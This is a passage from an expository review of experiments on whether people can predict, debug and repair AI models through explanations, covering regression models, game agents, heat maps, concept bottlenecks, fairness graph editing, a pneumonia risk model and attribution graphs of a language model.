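Tambwekar and Gombolay argue that people should be able to simulate an agent's behaviour in their heads so that they can debug it. There is a good case for this, since a doctor who can predict the lung-disease model and knows the disease can foresee that the model will give a false alarm for every smoker without a cough.

In the StarCraft experiment, people's experience with the game did not correlate significantly with their scores. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their simplified version was too different from the real game for experience to help. Another possible reason is that forward prediction tests only what people know about the model. Participants had to say what this particular agent would do, and knowing what a good player would do helps only if the agent is good. Experience should help much more when people have to recognise a bad move.

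Someone who can predict an agent might also notice a fault when the agent does something she did not expect, but this works only if its other moves rarely surprise her. Suppose a fault causes 50 of an agent's 1,000 moves, and nobody predicts those 50. StarCraft participants who were given abstract explanations predicted correctly about 68% of the time. If people predicted the other 950 moves that accurately, 304 of them would still be surprising, so only 14% of all surprises would point to the fault and the rest would be false alarms. Without explanations, accuracy was about 53%, and only 10% of surprises would point to the fault.

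Surprise doesn't help people find a fault that occurs consistently. If an agent never defends its base, people will soon learn to predict that it won't, and good explanations could even make the flaw seem more normal by giving a reason for it.

Correct predictions also don't show that someone could locate a fault. For example, one agent in a game might attack when it has more than 20 troops, and another when it has found the enemy's base. If these usually happen at about the same time, a participant can predict either agent's attacks without knowing its rule. An engineer who wants to stop the agent from attacking too early has to know which rule it follows, because she would change a different part of the program in each case.

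Prediction tests can get closer to this if they include cases where the two rules disagree, such as an agent with 25 troops that has not yet found the enemy. The four unfamiliar clips in the StarCraft experiment came closer to such a test because participants had to combine what they had learned from different explanations. They did slightly worse on these clips than on the familiar ones. Unfamiliar cases are more relevant to diagnosis, because a person who has only learned what an agent usually does can do well on familiar ones.

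## Experiments on whether people catch the errors of a model they can see into

People can predict an agent's next move without judging whether it is a good one, but other experiments require that judgement. Researchers show participants all or part of a model that makes mistakes and record whether they notice the mistakes or can locate them.

### Apartment prices with and without the equation

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results.

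All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts (number of bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients (the "clear" version) and others did not (the "black box" version). The predicted prices were the same in almost every case, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

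The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model to help them. The others practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had odd layouts, one with a single bedroom and two bathrooms, the other with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, as much as for 350 square feet of floor, and doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced both.

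People who saw the clear model with two features were the best at predicting it. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, a random person who had seen the two coefficients would do better than a random person from the other groups about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Seeing the coefficients did not help people notice mistakes. For the apartment with three bathrooms, participants with a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price than those with a black box (p = 0.003). For the apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price, but those with a clear model ended up further from the actual selling price. People with no model priced this apartment more accurately than people with one.

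On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by accepting its predictions unchanged. Participants given the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than those given the eight-feature black box, so knowing how the model worked didn't help them decide when to rely on it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the test under different conditions. The apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms appeared in all four experiments, so its results can be compared directly. The last column is again a rough calculation from the published statistics.

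| Experiment | Main change from the first experiment | People compared | Chance that the person with the clear model stayed closer to the wrong price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 998 | 55% |
| 2 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | 598 | 60% |
| 3 | Participants made their own estimates before learning about the model | 802 | 50% |
| 4, without a warning | Participants did not guess the model's prediction | 397 | 60% |
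| 4, with a warning | A message pointed out the odd layout | 403 | 50% |

The harm was modest, but it appeared in three separate samples. It disappeared when people made their own estimates first or when a message drew their attention to the layout.

### Information overload and other explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients caused *information overload*, so people who were busy with the model's numbers may not have noticed that the apartment was strange. The researchers also suggest an *anchoring effect*, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen or given. In the first two experiments, participants with the clear two-feature model could predict its inflated price quite accurately, so they had a high number in mind when they made their own estimate.

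The fourth experiment removed this anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. Those with the clear model still did worse, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation. The warning eliminated the difference for the usual three-bathroom apartment. For a more extreme one, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the difference was no longer significant with the warning (p = 0.101) but was still in the same direction, so the warning may not have completely solved the problem there.

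These results are consistent with the overload explanation but don't establish it. Two coefficients are not much information, and if the amount were the problem, people shown eight should have missed the odd layout more often than people shown two. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on whether people caught the mistakes.

Another possibility is that the coefficients made the wrong price look justified. Someone who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 has a reason to accept a high price for an apartment with three bathrooms. The AI is then wrong for a plausible reason, and a warning about the layout would help with that too.

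People may also have adopted the model's way of pricing. In a pilot study, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model made initial estimates closer to its predictions, perhaps because they had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this a potential benefit of simple, transparent models, and it probably is one when the model is right. But a person who prices apartments the way the model does has no independent way to notice when it is wrong.

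The experiments can't fully separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. If people miss errors because they are overloaded, designers should show less, and the researchers suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. If people miss errors because they absorb the model's rule, it would help more to have them commit to their own estimate before they see the model.

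### From one equation to several steps

The clear two-feature model is the simplest case of a displayed structural equation:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant.

Its causal graph has one arrow from bathrooms to price and another from floor area to price. A user can answer interventional questions with arithmetic, since one more bathroom always adds $350,000. The model is causally transparent by Dominici and colleagues' definition, and its users were better at predicting it. The experiments show that people can understand a model in this sense and still be slightly worse at noticing its mistakes.

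This result may not apply to larger causal graphs, because the price model has no steps between its inputs and its answer. Every input is a parent of the price, so tracing a wrong price back to its causes rules out none of the inputs. A graph with intermediate steps also lets people check the values at those steps against reality. In the small lung-disease model, a doctor who doubts that a patient is at high risk could test the patient for inflammation and compare the result with the model's value for I.

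An intermediate value could also act as a warning. If a model calculated the number of bathrooms per bedroom before predicting the price, the display would show a 3 for the odd apartment, and a user might stop to think about it. But the actual model was wrong because it didn't calculate this ratio. A causal graph can show such an omission only as a missing variable or arrow, which users can't notice unless they know it should be there.

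A graph with more steps also gives people more to read. People predicted the output of the clear eight-feature model less accurately than that of any other model, and in the StarCraft experiment, the more detailed causal explanations were not significantly better than no explanation. A larger graph might therefore help people who are already looking for mistakes to locate them, but make it harder for everyone else to notice them.

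The researchers themselves benefited from reading the equation. They designed the odd apartments by looking at the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for a general weakness, whereas their participants were pricing one apartment at a time, and transparency may be more useful for the first task.

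### Looking for bugs in a game player's reasoning

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, gave people the task of finding faults. Their agent plays a version of StarCraft II in which two sides send troops at each other along two lanes. Before each move, it does the following:

1. It ranks its possible actions and keeps the best 20.
2. It considers the enemy's most promising replies to each one.
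3. It predicts the state of the game that would result from each pair of actions.
4. It repeats the process from there to look one more round ahead.
5. It estimates the chance of winning from each final state, then works backwards to choose an action.

These predictions form a *search tree*, and participants saw part of the agent's tree, covering five of the 20 actions. The tree resembles a causal graph of a single decision, since each predicted state depends on the previous state and the actions taken. Unlike the hand-drawn graph in the earlier StarCraft experiment, it shows what the agent computed, but it doesn't show the rules for predicting each state, because neural networks make the predictions.

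The tree contained ten bugs that had arisen naturally during training. The researchers exaggerated some of them because people in pilot studies had rarely found the subtle ones. In one bug, the agent predicted that a single building would produce two "immortals" (a type of soldier) in one round, which the rules don't allow. In another, it gave one action a 0.1% chance of winning and a very similar action more than 99%.

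The 65 participants had at least ten hours of experience with strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. Everyone saw the same tree and knew they were looking for problems. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to follow *After-Action Review for AI* (AAR/AI), a checking routine based on the US Army's debriefings after training exercises. This group had to write down what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They also had to finish checking each row of the tree before starting the next, and could label the problems they found. The other 32 explored the tree however they liked.

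| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that identified a bug) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The routine had a large effect. By the same kind of calculation as before, a random person who used it found more bugs than one who didn't about 79% of the time. People with the routine found about three times as large a share of the bugs. Khanna and colleagues write that they were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but this figure is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities.

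Even with the routine, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. They also submitted about 11 reports each that didn't add a bug to their total, compared with between five and six for the other group. Some of these were repeats, but an engineer would still have had to read them all. Sessions were limited to two hours and the instructions didn't define a bug, so people might do better with more time and clearer instructions.

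People who followed the routine spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time rather than from the routine's questions. The experiment also can't show whether the tree helped, because everyone saw it. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues had earlier found that participants could use AAR/AI with explanations of this kind to show that the agent's predictions were false. That finding is evidence that people can find errors in a model's intermediate steps, but not that they find more than they would by watching the game.

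People's comments show how they spotted the errors. One person noticed that the health bar of an enemy base was low in one state and full in the next. Another counted nine marines in one part of the display and six in another. They could recognise such errors from the rules of the game or simple arithmetic, without knowing the best move. Intermediate values can therefore reveal a mistake to someone who doesn't know the right final answer, which is consistent with the argument about contradictory concepts.

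People who labelled problems with terms from the game, arithmetic or AI also tended to find more bugs, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. Thinking in these terms may have helped them recognise similar bugs elsewhere, or people who were better at finding bugs may have written more informative labels.

### Heat maps and misleading backgrounds

Many explanations of image classifiers are *feature attributions*, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. For a photograph, software usually displays the scores as a heat map. A heat map shows where the evidence came from but, unlike a causal graph, doesn't show which concepts the model detected there or how it combined them.

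*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether heat maps reveal faults that the researchers had planted. In one test, they trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds, and classified pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals with 97% accuracy. The heat maps correctly highlighted the background.

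The heat maps were much less useful for diagnosing other faults, because they often changed little when a fault was present. When the researchers gave some training images the wrong label, the heat maps for those images looked much the same as when the labels were right. Some methods produced nearly identical heat maps even after the researchers had replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers.

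Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw dog photographs with the model's predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The researchers compared a sound model with several faulty ones, using three kinds of heat map.

| Model | Median rating with each kind of heat map |
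|---|---|
| Sound | 4, 4, 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Trained on mislabelled images | 1, 2, 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on mislabelled images, but mostly because its predicted breeds were wrong. They also relied on the predicted breeds to reject a model with a randomised top layer and one tested on breeds it had not been trained to recognise. The heat maps had little influence on these decisions.

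When the model relied on the background, most participants said that the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. An explanation can therefore show people a fault without convincing them that it matters. The study had no comparison group that saw only the predictions, so it can't show how much the heat maps contributed. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people might rely less on labels in subjects that are less familiar to them than dogs.

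In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and others later tested how much it matters to know what to look for. They randomly assigned practitioners to two groups and told only one group about the misleading cues the model might be using. They concluded that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible cue if the practitioner already knows about the cue. Otherwise, the methods they tested did not reliably reveal that reliance.

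A causal graph could do better than a heat map here because it names the cue. In the lung-disease example, an arrow from "scanner tag" to "high risk" is easier to question than a bright patch in the corner of an image. But the graph can include this arrow only if its designer made the tag one of the model's variables, which probably means someone already suspected it. If the tag affects the answer through the image encoder, the graph will be no more informative than the heat map, and possibly less.

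### A graph of a language model's written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a graph makes mistakes in this reasoning easier to find. In the experiment, 125 undergraduates at two American universities each saw ten written solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. They judged whether each solution was correct and identified the wrong step if it wasn't.

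One of the problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In the graph format, each quantity is a node, and the connections between nodes are calculations. The number and size of the tiles give a width of 5 feet and a length of 10 feet, which give an area of 50 square feet. If a solution converted the width of 60 inches to 6 feet, a student could see which inputs the width was calculated from and follow the mistake to the final answer.

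| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong steps located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students with the graph did significantly better than students with plain text on both measures of accuracy. A randomly chosen student with the graph outperformed a randomly chosen student with plain text about 75% of the time at judging solutions and about 83% at locating the wrong step. No two formats differed significantly in speed.

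However, much of this advantage may not come from the graph. All three interactive formats had a summary of the problem, colours that linked each number to its source, and the problem and solution side by side. Interactive text and the graph also revealed one step at a time. People's accuracy at locating errors was 13 percentage points higher with interactive text than with plain text, and the graph added only another six points. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in how accurately people judged the solutions.

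Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, which is better than the average for any format, so the judgements are hard to interpret. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment also provides little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions. Locating the wrong step is a better test, because it can't be done by rejecting everything. The paper also reports exactly the same overall test statistic for judging solutions, locating errors and response time. At least some of these are probably copying mistakes, though the comparisons between individual formats have their own statistics.

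The graph represents only the language model's stated reasoning. The internal computation that produced the text might have reached the answer in a different way. In this experiment, Zhou and colleagues took solutions with deliberately inserted errors from an existing dataset and used a language model to convert them into the four formats, so the errors did not come from the model's own reasoning. A student who found the wrong step had corrected the mathematics but had learned nothing about why a model might make that mistake.

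The result is still relevant to causal graphs, because the students had to follow dependencies between named quantities and find the one that was wrong. It suggests that people can do this well when they can check each step themselves. However, the students had all taken mathematics beyond high school level, and the problems were meant for children.

### Why the results differ

The amount of information shown only partly explains these results. The students who checked mathematics with the graph saw one step at a time, and the people who searched for bugs in StarCraft saw only a selected part of the agent's tree. Both displays left out material that could have distracted them. But showing people less can also worsen their understanding. In *Too much, too little, or just right*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished between an explanation's *completeness* (how much of the truth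 it includes) and its *soundness* (whether what it includes is true). They found that completeness mattered more for people's understanding of an intelligent agent. Some kinds of additional information improved this understanding and made people more likely to think the explanations were worth their attention.

This finding is compatible with the apartment experiments, which measured something different. A more complete explanation may help people understand an agent but distract them from an unusual case. Diagnosis also requires a sounder explanation than general understanding does. A simplified rule that is roughly right can give someone a good idea of how a model behaves, but an engineer who relies on it may look for the error in the wrong step.

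Differences in what people knew about the task explain more. The students could do the arithmetic themselves, and the StarCraft players knew what the game allowed. People who priced apartments could see that three bathrooms were odd for a one-bedroom apartment, but they had no comparable rule for working out the right price. This fits Chen and colleagues' result that an explanation derived from a model can't improve people's understanding of the model's errors unless they already know something about the task.

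The task people were given also matters. The students and the StarCraft players were looking for errors, and the students met one in almost every solution. In the apartment experiments, participants estimated prices with a model that was usually helpful. A doctor using a model on a busy ward is in a position more like that of the apartment participants, since most of the model's outputs may be right and nobody tells her which ones to check.

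The studies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show how much each factor matters, so the best evidence comes from experiments that changed what people knew or did while keeping the explanation the same. A warning about odd layouts helped people deviate from a model's wrong price, whether or not they could see the coefficients. A checking routine roughly tripled the share of bugs that people found in the same search tree. Practitioners could use an explanation to detect a misleading cue only if they knew about the cue in advance.

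None of these experiments compared people who had a causal graph of a faulty learned model with people who had the same model and no graph. The apartment study came closest, though its model's graph would have only one step. People who could see the model's equation did no better than those who could not, and often slightly worse. A fair test of a larger graph would have to give both groups the same instructions and the same amount of time. Otherwise, a group given a graph and asked to look for errors might do better because of the request.

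## Experiments and cases in which people repaired a model

Someone who finds an error can correct that single prediction or change the model's general behaviour so that it stops making the same mistake. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) call the first a *local* edit and the second a *global* edit. In the small lung-disease model, setting S (smoker) to 0 for a misread patient is a local edit, and raising the threshold for inflammation from 0.5 to 1.0 is a global one.

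Global edits also correct cases that nobody has looked at yet, but a bad one causes more errors. The higher threshold prevents a false alarm for every smoker without a cough if the disease inflames only the lungs of smokers with a chronic cough, but if it inflames the lungs of all smokers, the same edit makes the model miss every smoker without a cough.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests oracle corrections, which are local edits, on a model that classifies images from written captions. For each image, the procedure looks up the concept most typical of the correct class and adds it to the caption. On images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. Software can also guide global edits, as in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), where a model trained on images and text guides the changes to another model's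 weights. In other experiments, people chose the edits.

### Teaching a program to sort messages

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email application and sorts messages into folders. They trained it on ten messages, five about hockey and five about baseball, and left another 1,185 unsorted. They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes each to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

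EluciDebug combines how many messages each folder already contains with how typical a message's words are of each folder. To rate a word, it counts the word's appearances in a folder and adds a small number, normally 1, so that a word that has never appeared there doesn't get a probability of zero. A word that has appeared once in hockey messages and never in baseball messages therefore starts with counts of 2 and 1.

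The 40 people in the explanation group could see this evidence for each message. They could also add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change a word's importance, which changes the number the program adds to its count. If a user raised the hockey number from 1 to 5 in this example, the counts would become 6 and 1, and the word would count roughly three times as strongly toward hockey. The 37 people in the control group had a version with no explanations or word controls and could teach the program only by labelling messages.

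| | Control group | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled per person | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy score, using the program's list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy score, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The F1 accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program puts messages in the wrong folder or leaves them out of the right one. The explanation group's programs scored higher at the end of the session, although its members made fewer changes (about 108 each, including changes to words, compared with 182 in the control group). When Kulesza and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of changes, the control group never scored higher.

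The third row of the table complicates this result. During the session, the control group's programs used only the ten words that the software chose as most informative. When the researchers later let the programs use every word in the labelled messages, the control group's average rose by 17 points, about twice the explanation group's earlier advantage. People with plenty of examples to label may therefore do better by labelling them than by adjusting the model. Explanations and word controls are more useful when examples are scarce, or when someone wants a change that the existing examples don't illustrate.

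The experiment also can't separate the benefit of seeing the explanation from the benefit of being able to act on it. A person in the control group who guessed that "stanley" was a good clue for hockey, because of the Stanley Cup, had no way to give the program that information. Understanding correlated with accuracy (0.28), but this figure combines both groups, so it may mostly reflect that the explanation group scored higher on both measures.

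The gain in understanding is also less certain because, during the test, only the explanation group had a sheet listing the important words for the test's examples. Most of the group's advantage came from recognising words that mattered to the program but had no obvious connection to the topic, which the sheet would have helped them do. They scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size, compared with 0.6 for the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who doesn't know about this effect could label dozens of hockey messages and unintentionally make the program favour hockey.

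### Removing concepts that do not belong

The participants who used EluciDebug were improving a program trained on too few examples. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave people models with a more specific fault. In one scenario, every training image of a keyboard also contained a cat, so the model learned to treat cats as evidence for keyboards and became unreliable on keyboards without cats.

Their method turns an existing neural network into a concept bottleneck model. It measures how strongly the network's representation of an image matches each concept in a list, then calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of those matches. Setting the weight of "cat" to 0 in the score for "keyboard" removes the arrow from "cat" to "keyboard" for every future image.

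Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers each edited nine such models. For each model, they saw the ten concepts that counted most strongly towards the affected class and chose which to remove. They didn't know what the planted fault was, and learned how their edits had affected accuracy only after finishing all nine. On average, they spent 34 seconds on each model and removed between three and four concepts.

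| Edit | Average accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Removing concepts at random | 60.4% |
| Removing the participants' choices | 71.9% |
| Greedy removal | 74.0% |
| Retraining on images from the new setting | 82.4% |

Random removal took out as many concepts as the participant had, so the 11.5-point difference shows that people's choices mattered. Greedy removal took out the same number, but at each step the software chose the concept whose removal most improved accuracy on images from the new setting. People achieved about 80% of greedy removal's gain without seeing any of those images. Greedy removal isn't necessarily optimal, because the best single removal at each step may not lead to the best combination. In three of the nine scenarios, participants did better on average than the greedy software.

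This is unusually good evidence that people can use a display of a model's internals to repair it. The fault was an arrow that should not exist, the kind of fault a causal graph should make easiest to recognise, and the researchers measured the effect on images the model had not seen. But they had already narrowed the search by telling participants which class to repair and showing them only ten concepts, and the instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to the class. Someone debugging a model in practice might first have to discover that it performed poorly on keyboards.

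The results varied greatly by fault. Participants raised accuracy on keyboards from 52% to 79%, but in a scenario where televisions had appeared with fireplaces, they raised it only from 42% to 46%. Greedy removal reached 48% in that scenario and retraining reached 88%, so removing a few of the displayed concepts could not fix most of the problem.

A separate experiment without participants shows that a correct diagnosis can still lead to a poor repair. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took ten models and removed from each the concept they knew to be misleading. Accuracy on the affected class rose by only about 3 points on average, and it fell slightly in three models. Removing a large weight reduces the total score for that class, so the model may choose other classes too often. When the researchers increased the remaining weights to compensate, the average gain rose to about 9 points and accuracy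 fell in none of the models. A user who correctly identified "cat" as the problem might not have known that the other weights needed adjusting.

The gain was smaller, about 6 points, in a hybrid version of the model that lets some information bypass the concepts. After a user removes the concept, the network can still pass on information about the cat this way.

### Editing a causal graph of the data

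Word weights and concept weights correspond to very simple causal graphs, in which every arrow points directly to the answer. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) lets people edit a larger graph to make a model's predictions fairer, but that graph describes the training data, not how the model computes its answer.

A user of D-BIAS goes through four stages:

1. An algorithm infers a causal graph from a table of data, and the software estimates the strength of each arrow.
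2. The user corrects arrows that look wrong. After each change, the software shows whether the graph fits the data better or worse.
3. The user weakens or deletes arrows that represent unfair influences.
4. The software generates a new dataset from the edited graph, on which a developer can train a model.

The software calculates each affected variable as a constant plus a contribution from each of its parents. A parent x with strength β contributes αβx + (1 − α)βr, where α is the proportion of the arrow that the user has kept and r is a random value with a distribution similar to x's. If the user deletes the arrow from gender to working hours, α is 0, so the software computes each person's hours as if it had drawn their gender at random.

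Ghai and Mueller edited a causal graph of American census records from 1994, in which 31% of men and 12% of women earned more than $50,000. The algorithm had drawn an arrow from marital status to gender, which they reversed because marriage can't determine a person's sex. They then deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of work and working hours, but kept the one from working hours to income because they considered it fair. The gap between the shares of men and women earning more than $50,000 fell from 19 to 6 percentage points.

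A model trained on the new data was 75% accurate, compared with 82% for one trained on the original data without the gender column. The researchers measured accuracy against the original incomes, which include the gap they wanted to reduce, so the lower score doesn't necessarily make the new model worse. Which model is better depends on whether someone wants to predict incomes as they were or as they would be under fairer conditions.

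The researchers made these edits themselves. In their user study, ten participants, mostly computer science graduate students, used both D-BIAS and a tool that appeared to remove bias automatically. The automatic tool was a mock-up, and the researchers set its results to match the best that D-BIAS could achieve. Participants rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding.

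The study can't show whether people who edit a graph remove more bias than an algorithm does, because the researchers fixed the automatic tool's results in advance. All ten participants completed five tasks with correct solutions, including identifying variables that stood in for gender or race, but they could ask a moderator for help throughout. The study gives some evidence that people can operate such a tool, but none that the graph helps them find a fault in a trained model.

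### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

One of the best-known repairs in medical machine learning began in the mid-1990s, when a large research project tested whether software could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

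In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that the rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

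The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without information about asthma, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They instead chose logistic regression, a simpler model. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could change asthma's weight directly.

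Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. This *generalized additive model* has a curve for each feature that shows how much each value raises or lowers a patient's risk score. The model adds up these contributions, and some from pairs of features, to get the score. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the original system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so researchers recognised these patterns only in the newer model.

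An expert can easily repair the model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall. Retraining the model without the asthma feature would be less predictable, because the curves for features correlated with asthma would change. The curve for chronic lung disease, for example, might then show some of the same misleading pattern.

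Caruana and colleagues describe this repair but don't test it, and a test would be difficult. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate in the recorded data, so a model that correctly treated them as vulnerable would probably look less accurate on that data. Choosing how far to raise the curve would also require knowing how these patients would have fared without intensive care, which the data don't include. It would be unethical to withhold care to find out.

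Whether the asthma curve is an error depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model is suitable for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. The model learned to predict how many patients will die under existing care, which is what an insurer wants to know, but a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know the patient's risk without it.

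### Redrawing curves by hand

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors make such repairs without writing code. A doctor can drag or smooth a curve, then see how the change affects the model's performance and which patients it affects. The tool records each edit and the reason for it, so that the doctor or a colleague can reverse it later.

In one example, a doctor replaces an uneven part of the pneumonia model's age curve with a gradual rise in risk between the ages of 81 and 87. It is unclear whether this corrects a mistake, because Caruana and colleagues had noticed a jump in risk at about 86 and could not determine its cause. The jump might have been an artefact of the model, or doctors might have treated patients over 85 differently. Smoothing the curve would correct an artefact, but it would hide a real difference in treatment that the hospital might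 want to investigate.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports that two physicians used the tool to edit models that predict the risk from sepsis and pneumonia. The research team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital. This setting is more realistic than an experiment with photographs of cats and keyboards, but because the physicians were part of the research team, their success may not be typical of doctors who are new to the tool.

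These cases show that experts can read a model, object to part of it and change that part. But we can't tell from them how often experts succeed, because nobody planted a known number of faults and counted how many the experts missed. The pneumonia model could contain other harmful patterns that look medically plausible, and a doctor reading the curves would have no reason to question them.

The cases also lack a comparison with other ways of finding the same fault. The asthma pattern was in the patients' records, so a table of death rates by condition could have revealed it without a model. The readable rules and curves may still have helped by giving researchers a reason to look, but measuring that benefit would take an experiment.

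### Edits that make a model worse

People can damage a model without meaning to. In the concept-removal study, each of the 30 participants improved accuracy on average across the nine models, but only eight improved every model. The other 22 each made at least one set of edits that left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. They could not see how their edits affected accuracy, so they had no opportunity to reconsider them.

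D-BIAS also makes it easy to do deliberate harm. Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income. In the resulting dataset, 38% of men and 1% of women earned more than $50,000, which widened the gap from 19 to 37 percentage points. Ghai and Mueller recommend choosing users carefully and point out that people can use the software's log to find out who made a harmful change. A small, well-meant edit can also have an unexpected effect, because errors in the simulated data may outweigh it.

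Kulesza and colleagues gave EluciDebug an unlimited undo button because earlier studies had shown that users' feedback can make predictions worse. The program also marks each prediction that has changed since the last edit. These features help only if the user can tell whether a change was an improvement. Participants could easily tell because the messages were about hockey and baseball, and they could read one and know where it belonged.

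A performance score can help when users can't judge each case themselves, but it can also discourage a good repair. Suppose someone removes "cat" from the keyboard model and tests it on images like those in its training data, where every keyboard comes with a cat. Accuracy could well fall, because the edit removes a clue that works perfectly on those images. A doctor who corrected the asthma curve and tested the model on past patients could also see its score fall, and might undo the edit.

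## Causal graphs extracted from language models

The participants in these repair studies worked with models whose parts already had labels, such as a word, a concept or a patient's age. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far, using billions of unlabelled weights. Designers who build a causal graph into a model choose its variables before training, but researchers who study a language model have to find the variables afterwards, work out which ones affect which, and check that the resulting graph describes the original model.

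### Building a graph of one answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) extracts causal graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Each graph, called an *attribution graph*, shows which internal features led to one particular output. The model's neurons make poor variables for these graphs because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *transcoder*, to imitate the neurons using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas, and a researcher can name a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

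To make a graph for one prompt, the researchers go through five steps:

1. They run the prompt with features in place of the neurons. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's activity, they add an *error node* to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
2. They copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and hold them fixed. The graph therefore can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.
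3. They calculate how strongly each feature affects later features and the output, then delete the features and arrows that contribute little.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand and name the groups.
5. They suppress or replace a group in the original model and check whether the rest changes as the graph predicts.

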